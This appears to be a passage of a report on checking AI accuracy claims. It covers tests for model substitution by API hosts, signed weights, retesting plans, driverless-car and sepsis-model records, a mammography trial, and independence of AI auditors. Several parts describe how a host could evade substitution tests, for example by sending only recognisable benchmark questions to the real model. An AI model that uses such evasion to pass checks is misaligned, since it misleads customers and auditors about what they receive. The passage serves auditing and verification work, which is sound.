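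Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and tried changes on small groups of users first. It admits that its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

A test can miss a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and all of them get wrong answers, accuracy falls by at most 0.8 percentage points, which a 500-question test with a margin of error of 2.6 points either way would not detect. But the harm was concentrated, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again with the next one. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

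The faults also varied by host. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, so the company had trouble obtaining examples of the failures its users had seen.

Outsiders can't check these percentages, which come from Anthropic's logs, or Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand. But Anthropic does admit specific failures in the report and gives dates that users could compare with their own experience. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system, where they could catch a routing fault that tests run elsewhere would miss.

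### How a customer can test for substitution

A host could also save money by answering with a cheaper model without telling users. Asking the model its name proves little, because a system prompt can make it give a different one. Comparing single answers doesn't work either, because when Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts with randomness turned off, no host's answers exactly matched those of a local copy.

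Gao and colleagues instead compare the distribution of answers, using a two-sample test:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Collect ten answers to each from the host and ten from a reference copy, with the same settings.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character.
3. Average these counts for pairs from the host ($A$), pairs from the reference ($R$) and mixed pairs ($X$), and calculate
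$$D = A + R - 2X.$$
4. Shuffle the labels "host" and "reference" many times, recalculating $D$ each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

If both sources run the same model, mixed pairs should be as similar as the others, and $D$ should be close to zero. With $A$ = 14, $R$ = 12 and $X$ = 11, $D$ is 4.

In simulations with altered models, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77%. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 Llama services, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang disclosed that he co-founded Together AI, one of the nine hosts. Together AI's services all passed, and the hosts did not see the study before it was published.

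A flagged service isn't necessarily less accurate. The measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how much programming scores differed. The test is also easy to evade. Cai and colleagues found that when a host used an 8-bit version for a fifth of the answers, the test did no better than chance. A host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

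The probability of each token gives a much stronger signal, but four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 did not report it.

A substituted model is also harder to detect because hosts legitimately choose their own temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, adjusted two earlier tests to tolerate these choices and ran them on 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by another model. Neither test detected the substitution.

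Their own method runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising it finds each answer:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is its expected value under the model at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. A different temperature shifts all the answers together, so the method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers with $z$ above 3 and, for short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, flags the host if there are more than seven in 200.

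None of the 26 ordinary services tested had a false-alarm rate above 7%. When a tenth of the answers were replaced, the method detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. But the method had trouble detecting the most tempting substitute, the previous version of the same model. In one setting, it caught that version at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from it. In 79% to 99% of audits, the method also flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt, but it passed hosts using 4-bit weights when the answers were short.

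Testing whether a service runs the model it claims to run requires a trustworthy copy of that model for comparison. For closed models, the nearest substitute is the developer's own service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared three unofficial resellers with the developers' services. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through each reseller. Of 24 services examined, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their style of answering, though such a test can't prove which model was running. Researchers had used these three resellers and 14 others in 187 papers.

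The building firm mainly needs to know whether the product still reads its bills correctly. It could keep 200 bills with checked answers and send them again from time to time, mixed in with ordinary work so that they don't stand out. Suppose the product now fails on 12 bills it used to read correctly and succeeds on two it used to get wrong. Accuracy has then fallen by 5 percentage points, plus or minus 3.6. The test wouldn't reveal the cause of the drop, but it could detect one caused by a bad template or a new filter as well as by a different model.

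### Tying an answer to its weights

In verifiable inference, each answer comes with evidence that particular weights produced it. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes three main approaches. Two of them, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, can also certify a test score.

The third is recomputation. The host records its inputs and outputs, and an auditor with access to the weights reruns a random sample. If a share $s$ of the answers came from another model and a rerun always exposes them, the chance of catching at least one in $n$ reruns is

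$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

If 1% of answers are substituted, rerunning 300 of them gives a 95% chance of detecting at least one substitution. But a rerun can differ from the original answer even when nothing was substituted, because of rounding and the way some models route each token to different parts of the network. A prototype presented at the workshop accounts for these differences.

By 2026 the technology worked, but few customers could use it. Enclaves are fast enough for everyday service. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of about 3% in total output on an H100 handling 64 requests at once. But enclaves don't yet suit the largest models, which take up several terabytes of memory. Proofs still take too much computation to produce for every answer, but they are practical for spot checks. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs outputs so that others can attribute them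 to specific weights.

### Signed files and component lists

A simpler safeguard is for the developer to sign a list of the hashes of a model's files, so a host or customer who downloads the model can confirm that it is complete and unaltered.

The signature covers only the file on disk. Serving software can load a correctly signed 16-bit file and convert it to 8 bits in memory without changing the file's hash. Checking the hash of Kimi K2's weights would not have revealed the faulty prompt template either, because fixing the template did not change the weights.

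A component list covers more of the system. Software companies already publish lists of the parts in their programs, known as software bills of materials. For the invoice reader, the list would need the version or hash of:

- the weights, and their precision when running
- the tokenizer and prompt template
- the serving software and its settings, including output limits
- the system prompt
- the program that converts PDFs to text
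- any filters, search tools and other models

If the testing firm attaches this list to its results, the building firm can compare it with the list for the product it uses now. Without attestation, the building firm has only the supplier's word that the lists are accurate. Even a complete list can't record a fault like Anthropic's, in which the components were correct but received the wrong requests.

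### When to test again

Retesting everything after every change would cost too much, so the size of the new test should depend on what changed. For the invoice reader, a reasonable plan might be:

| Change | New test |
|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned weights | A full test on a fresh sample of bills |
| New host, serving software or precision | The 200 saved bills, plus some very long ones |
| New system prompt, template or settings | The 200 saved bills, with a separate check of the output format |
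| New filter, search tool or PDF converter | The 200 saved bills, plus cases that the new part is meant to handle |
| No known change | The 200 saved bills, once a month |

Long bills belong in the second row because short tests can miss some faults. Moonshot includes a test with very long answers to expose memory errors and the effects of low precision. If accuracy on the saved bills drops by more than the margin of error, the firm needs a full test before it relies on the old score again. It also needs one if its suppliers start sending a different kind of bill, even if the product hasn't changed.

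The firm can ask for a dated model version that the host promises not to alter, and for notice of changes to the other components. Even if it gets both, it should run the monthly check, because a supplier can't report a fault it hasn't found. Anthropic's first fault lasted almost a month before the company fixed it.

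## What can records from real use show about accuracy?

Besides the 200 saved bills in the building firm's monthly check, the invoice reader handles every new bill that arrives. Suppose it read 12,000 in its first year, and the clerks corrected 240 of them. The firm might conclude that the product got 98% of bills right. Unlike a benchmark score, this figure reflects the firm's own suppliers and ordinary working days. But it could still be wrong, for several reasons:

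- The right answer is often unknown. If a clerk doesn't notice a wrong total, the bill counts as a success.
- The right answer can arrive late. A supplier may take months to complain about an underpaid bill.
- Acting on an output can change what happens next. If the product flags a bill as fraudulent and the firm refuses to pay it, nobody may ever learn whether it was genuine.
- Somebody decides what to log. If the product records only corrections made on its own screen, an error that a clerk fixes later in the accounts leaves no trace.

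Records of driverless cars and hospital software have the same problems. Errors in both fields can kill people, and outsiders have had enough data to measure some of the effects.

### What American driving records contain

Companies and regulators usually collect data from real use to monitor a system or comply with a rule. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that people then treat these data as if they were designed to compare systems. Their main example is driverless cars in the US, for which there are three kinds of evidence.

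The oldest of these records are California's disengagement reports. Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars there have had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how far the cars drove and how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). A company whose drivers step in at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one whose drivers wait, even if the cars are equally good. The reports also leave out simulations, driving in other states and services that run under a commercial permit. The DMV says they are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

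California has since dropped disengagement reports, which "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under the rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which the DMV adopted in April, companies instead report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. The DMV's draft defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. This definition leaves less to a company's judgement than "another concern" did.

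The second kind of evidence is crash reports. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has used its Standing General Order to require companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The reports help identify dangerous faults, but they don't include how far each company's cars drove. NHTSA also raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so fewer reports after that date don't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

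Finally, some studies combine crash reports with mileage. In the best-known early example, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analyzed its first 7.14 million miles without a human driver. It found 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers have, and 80% fewer crashes with injuries.

### Why a count needs a denominator

Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, such as miles driven or patients seen. Suppose two fictional companies, Arrow and Birch, report their crashes for the same year:

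| | Arrow | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 300 | 280 |
| Miles driven | 100 million | 40 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| … in suburbs | 2.0 (180 in 90 million) | 1.0 (10 in 10 million) |
| … in city centres | 12.0 (120 in 10 million) | 9.0 (270 in 30 million) |

Birch has slightly fewer crashes than Arrow, and a lower crash rate per mile both in suburbs and in city centres. Arrow looks safer overall, with less than half Birch's crash rate per mile, only because three-quarters of Birch's driving is in city centres, where both companies crash far more often.

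For most real companies, outsiders can't even reach the third row. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 488 relevant incidents for Waymo and 141 for its former rival Cruise between 2021 and 2024. Only Waymo published its mileage in enough detail, so these figures can't show which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

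### Four ways for a comparison to go wrong

Lin and colleagues describe four mismatches between operational data and the claims people base on them. The first is weak construct validity, which means the data don't measure what the claim is about. For example, a disengagement records a safety driver's decision, not how safely the car drives. The second is missing or incomparable exposure data. The third is a difference in conditions, as with Birch's city centres. A low crash rate in sunny Phoenix may not carry over to a snowy city.

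The fourth mismatch, capture, concerns how events get into the data, and it can be large enough to reverse a result. Human drivers report only some of their crashes to the police, whereas Waymo had to tell NHTSA about any physical contact. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the written account of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. For Waymo's driverless cars, they answered "yes" for 25 incidents, "maybe" for 39 and "no" for 308. Over about 50 million miles, these answers allow three very different comparisons with human drivers, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles:

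| Waymo incidents counted | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (64) | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only (25) | 0.5 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues chose the middle row, a cautious choice because it counts every doubtful case against Waymo. The top row would compare every scrape by a Waymo car with only the more serious crashes by human drivers.

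The reports also need a lot of cleaning. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records but found only 977 separate incidents, partly because Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both had to report each Cruise crash. They dropped about a quarter of the incidents because the car was off public roads, a human was driving, or the incident wasn't really a crash, such as when the car had only run over small debris.

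*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) describes further ways to misread the same data. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a car with nobody at the wheel, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searched the 2021–2024 records for "None" would get 455 Waymo incidents and only one from another company. Towing is a poor sign of a serious crash, because companies tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the self-driving car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did.

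Companies also write the accounts of their own crashes. Jang used an AI model to read them and compared its answers with separate data on which parts of the vehicles touched. These data showed that the self-driving car had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model's answers matched in only seven. Jang attributes the mismatch to how the companies framed the events. The accounts also omit facts. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag went off, the model classified 20 as too minor to report to the police, and none of those 20 accounts mentioned the airbag.

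### How far outsiders have confirmed Waymo's results

The IIHS study is the closest thing to an independent replication, since IIHS paid for it and its method differs from Waymo's. Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' in every city except Austin. The Austin rate was 3% higher, but this is weak evidence because it is based on two crashes.

The study was not fully independent of Waymo. Waymo supplied both the mileage and the accounts of the crashes, so the study would probably not have revealed overstated mileage or unreported crashes. Two of the three researchers had also worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for studies of this kind.

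Insurance claims provide a partial check, because people outside the company file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the general driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo published this analysis too, so it isn't independent, although it uses a different source of data.

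By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places, a reduction of 82%. For the years to 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. The reductions are similar, but both rates are more than twice as high in Waymo's analysis. Waymo counts every alleged injury and raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. IIHS makes no such adjustment and leaves out Waymo's minor incidents.

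In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Neither choice is clearly wrong, but estimates of how much safer Waymo is in San Francisco depend heavily on which one is used. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than the average human driver is much stronger than the evidence for an exact percentage.

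Crashes can also injure fewer people because some cars are empty, not because the crashes are gentler. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the 64 crashes IIHS studied had nobody inside. Self-driving and human-driven cars differ in the share of their crashes that injure someone, and Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of that difference.

### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who uses operational data to compare systems should first write an "evaluation contract". This is not a legal document but a statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. For the claim that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people do, the IIHS study could fill it in like this:

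| The contract must state | IIHS's answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What the data measure | Crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police | A low crash rate doesn't cover other problems, such as blocking an ambulance |
| Exposure | Miles without a human driver, from Waymo; miles by people, from the highway authority | Nobody outside Waymo has checked its mileage |
| Conditions | Four urban areas, 2021–2024, without motorways | Other cities, motorways, and exactly matching streets |
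| Capture | Three people read each account, and at least two had to agree | Missing details, and crashes that people don't report |
| Access and independence | IIHS did the analysis with Waymo's data | A test with data that Waymo doesn't control |

Lin and colleagues present the contract as a concept and haven't tried it out. The operator has both the best data and the strongest interest in the result, and the contract's last row reflects this tension, which they don't think anyone can fully remove. They advise starting with the claim and then asking which data it needs. A company that starts with the data it happens to have will tend to make whatever claim they seem to support.

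### How much use it takes to rule out rare failures

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time it is used, independently of the other times. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ uses is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

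If a system's true error rate were higher than $3/n$, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting $n$ randomly chosen cases all right. So if the invoice reader makes no errors on 200 randomly chosen bills, the building firm can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than 1.5% of such bills, but not that it fails on fewer than 1%.

The same formula works for miles. In the places and years that IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had none in 50 million miles. The upper limit on their rate is therefore 3 per 50 million miles, or 6 per 100 million, so their record doesn't rule out a fatal crash rate 2.7 times that of human drivers.

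Showing a rate below 2.2 takes 136 million miles without a single fatal crash, and each fatal crash raises the distance:

| Fatal crashes | Upper limit for $n$ miles | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/n$ | 136 million |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ | 215 million |
| 2 | $6.3/n$ | 286 million |
| 3 | $7.8/n$ | 352 million |

A good system will probably need one of the lower rows. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would be involved in an average of 1.5 fatal crashes over 136 million miles, including crashes that others caused, and would have only a 22% chance of being in none. This is why Lin and colleagues estimate that rare, severe outcomes require hundreds of millions of miles of exposure.

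Shorter distances can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. California's new rules require 50,000 miles in each testing phase before a company can offer a commercial service with ordinary cars. A car with no crashes over that distance could still have a true rate of 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate for police-reported crashes. The state also asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and any conclusion about safety has to rest mostly on that argument.

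The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but companies update their software while the miles add up. Counting a more common event can give an answer sooner. Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and show about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from its benchmark. That is strong evidence about serious crashes in general, but weaker evidence about deaths unless the software prevents fatal crashes about as well as it prevents other serious ones.

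### Testing a sepsis model with hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was proprietary, but hospitals recorded its scores and what later happened to each patient, so researchers could test it without Epic's help.

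The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level used in the study, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

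Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a fair point about the alerts, since a hospital can choose a different threshold, but it doesn't explain the AUROC, which depends on how the model ranks patients and not on the threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUROCs from other hospitals, from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

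One likely cause was that the first model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's correct predictions could include infections that doctors had suspected first.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. This time the outside results largely agreed with the company's. Epic reported AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 at their four. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

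A model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a nurse can also get many alerts for one patient. Counting each score separately, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one that correctly warned of sepsis within 12 hours.

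The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the study excluded patients who already met the sepsis criteria by then. They made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

### When a prediction changes the answer

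The study used patient records alone to determine who had sepsis, with no separate check. It counted patients as having sepsis if their records showed failing organs and a suspected infection. An infection counted as suspected if a doctor had ordered both a culture (a laboratory test for germs) and antibiotics. The study would therefore miss patients who had sepsis but were not treated for it.

An alert can therefore change the records used to judge whether it was correct. If the model flags a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis, the doctor may order a culture and antibiotics to be safe. The records then meet the definition of sepsis, and the false alarm looks correct. If a correct alert leads to early treatment and the patient's organs never fail, the alert looks like a false alarm.

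Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the new model's accuracy. They think the effect was small because the share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the switch and the hospitals had already been getting alerts from the old model. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the new model raised alerts that could influence doctors' orders, while the old one ran silently in the background. The new model's lead may therefore be somewhat exaggerated, though it performed better at every site and threshold, including when the researchers used only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

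Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The study can't show whether the model saves lives, because it had no comparable group of patients without alerts.

### What a randomised trial adds

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, software scored the X-rays, marked suspicious spots and sent each woman's X-rays to either one or two radiologists.

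| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With random assignment, only chance decides which women get the AI, so the two groups should have similar ages, breast density and risk of cancer, including risks that nobody measured. If clinics had chosen whether to use AI, the ones that adopted it might also have had better equipment, and nobody could have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the equipment.

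When a radiologist clears a woman, the records show only that nobody saw a cancer. Follow-up adds evidence that isn't available on the day of the screening. The trial followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

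That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The trial was designed only to test whether AI would make interval cancers more than 20% more common, and the upper limit of 18% is just low enough to rule that out. This matters because the AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and the main worry was that less reading would mean more missed cancers.

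The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation because the two groups seem to have had different numbers of cancers. If the 82 missed cancers were 19.5% of the total, the AI group had about 420 cancers, 338 of them found at screening. The same calculation gives about 355 in the control group, 262 of them found at screening. Two random groups of the same size should have about the same number of cancers. Chance may explain some of the extra 65 in the AI group. Others may be cancers that would otherwise have appeared after the two years, or would never have caused any trouble. The sensitivity figure counts every cancer found at screening as a success, although finding a harmless one doesn't help the patient.

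Public bodies and cancer charities paid for the trial, and its protocol fixed the main outcome in advance, so the researchers couldn't choose the most favorable one afterward. The result applies to radiologists working with one version of the software, not to the software alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* identifies that version as Transpara 1.7. In a separate set of X-rays, version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but did no better on interval cancers. A clinic that buys the newer version has good reason to expect similar results, but the trial didn't test that version.

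### Planning the records in advance

A hospital can't run a trial of 106,000 people after every update, so it also needs routine monitoring. In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked for public comment on how to measure how AI devices perform in real use. One of the hardest parts is accounting for the effect of alerts on doctors. Wong and colleagues note that this problem has no standard solution.

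Lin and colleagues advise developers to plan such measurements before a system goes into use, because unrecorded exposure or failures may be impossible to recover later. A hospital could run a new model silently for a few weeks before switching on its alerts. It could also run a small trial by first turning the alerts on in randomly chosen wards.

The building firm has an easier task, because the right total for a bill exists whether or not the product reads it correctly. The firm should log every bill, the product's original output and the version that produced it. An accountant could then check a random 300 of the year's 12,000 bills against the suppliers' ledgers, including bills that nobody had questioned.

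Suppose the accountant finds that the product misread 15 of the 300, and that the clerks had corrected only six of those. The product's error rate is then about 5% (with an interval from 3% to 8%), rather than the 2% estimated from corrections alone. The clerks catch only about two errors in five, so roughly 360 misread bills went into the accounts uncorrected that year.

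## Who should check the evidence, and what do the rules require?

The building firm can rely on its accountant's finding that the invoice reader misread 15 of 300 bills, because the firm chose the accountant, paid for the work and saw the whole result. If the invoice company advertises a similar check by an accountant it hired itself, other buyers can't tell who picked the bills, or whether the company commissioned several checks and withheld the worse results.

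### What makes an outside result independent

Suppose the invoice company hires five honest laboratories to test the same version of its product, each on its own random sample of 500 bills, and the contracts let the company choose which report to publish. If the true accuracy is 90%, the best of the five scores will average about 91.5%, the same as if the company had run five tests itself and picked the best. Buyers then see a third-party report that overstates the product's accuracy, even though every laboratory did its work properly.

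The company can also shape the result by choosing the test. A laboratory that may test only one-page typed bills cannot report on handwritten ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives a similar safety example in which a developer hires a firm for a narrow assessment and customers mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the entire system. The firm's objectivity is also in doubt if it helped design the safeguards it assesses. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may do this work.

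Many recent proposals concern embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company, ideally with the same access as an employee. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions include:

- AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator, or do other significant business with it.
- No payment or other reward depends on the findings.
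- The evaluator has full editorial control.
- The evaluator discloses its methods, its findings, its access and the terms of the work.
- Each company uses several evaluators, who may say where they disagree.

Financial auditors face stricter rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that registered US audit firms must describe in writing all relationships that might affect their independence, before accepting a client and every year afterwards. The paper also explains why editorial control is hard to negotiate. A developer has good reason to check a report for trade secrets before publication, but a long review can delay bad news or discourage the evaluator from reporting it.

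### How deep the access goes

Evaluators and developers often use "access" to mean different things. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
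| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal values, such as token probabilities | Substantial | A large improvement in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box: see all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

They treat time as a separate part of access. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days before a release, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

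These levels are for finding dangerous abilities, which a tester with too little access may miss. Deeper access can also make an accuracy figure more precise. A tester who can see the probability that a model gives to each option in a multiple-choice test does not need to estimate it from repeated runs. This removes the variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from testing a limited number of questions.

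For most accuracy claims, though, black-box access to the right version is enough for a new test. Someone checking the invoice reader needs a version that stays fixed during the test and permission to send it many invoices. To check the company's own figure, they also need its item-level records and a list of its runs. The model's weights wouldn't show how many bad runs the company had left out.

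Developers have reasons to limit access, because token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements could manage most of these risks. Secure enclaves, as in Google's double-blind pilot, are another option.

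### Why access alone is not evidence

After several leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators see their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* asked how to ensure that the results would be useful. Suppose an evaluator spends three months inside the invoice company, reads every file and then publishes one sentence saying that the accuracy testing was satisfactory. Despite this access, readers still have only an unsupported claim, now from the evaluator instead of the company. They need to know what the evaluator tested, what would have counted as a failure and how the result compared with that standard.

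*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that evaluators be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding. Otherwise, a company could withhold its worst records and pass because the evaluator found nothing wrong in the rest.

When evaluators get access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version, shortly before release, can't catch dangers that arise earlier, while the company uses the model internally. This argument is weaker for accuracy, because customers care about the released version, so a late test is the right one. However, an evaluator who arrives earlier can also count the versions the company tried and rejected.

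Access can also be narrower than promised. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

### AVERI's assurance levels

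Readers of an audit also need to know how much confidence it justifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI companies' safety and security. AVERI, one of the testers in the double-blind pilot, led the proposal.

| Level | Length and access | What it could miss | Estimated cost | When feasible (as of January 2026) |
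|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and interviews | Problems in parts the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
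| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections and checks of the hardware | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

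An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without verifying them. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, looks for cherry-picked results and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. These checks address several of the main doubts about a developer's accuracy figure. A similar check of the invoice reader should cost far less than these estimates, because the auditor would test one product rather than examine a whole company.

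Brundage and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about a company from one part of it. A company might submit its best-behaved model for audit while selling five others, or change a filter or system prompt after the audit. They therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to become invalid when those conditions change.

Many of them work for organisations that evaluate, insure or advise AI companies, and which could gain work if audits became common. But their proposal would restrict auditors by requiring public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3, the audited company could no longer pay the auditor directly.

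### Carnegie Mellon's framework

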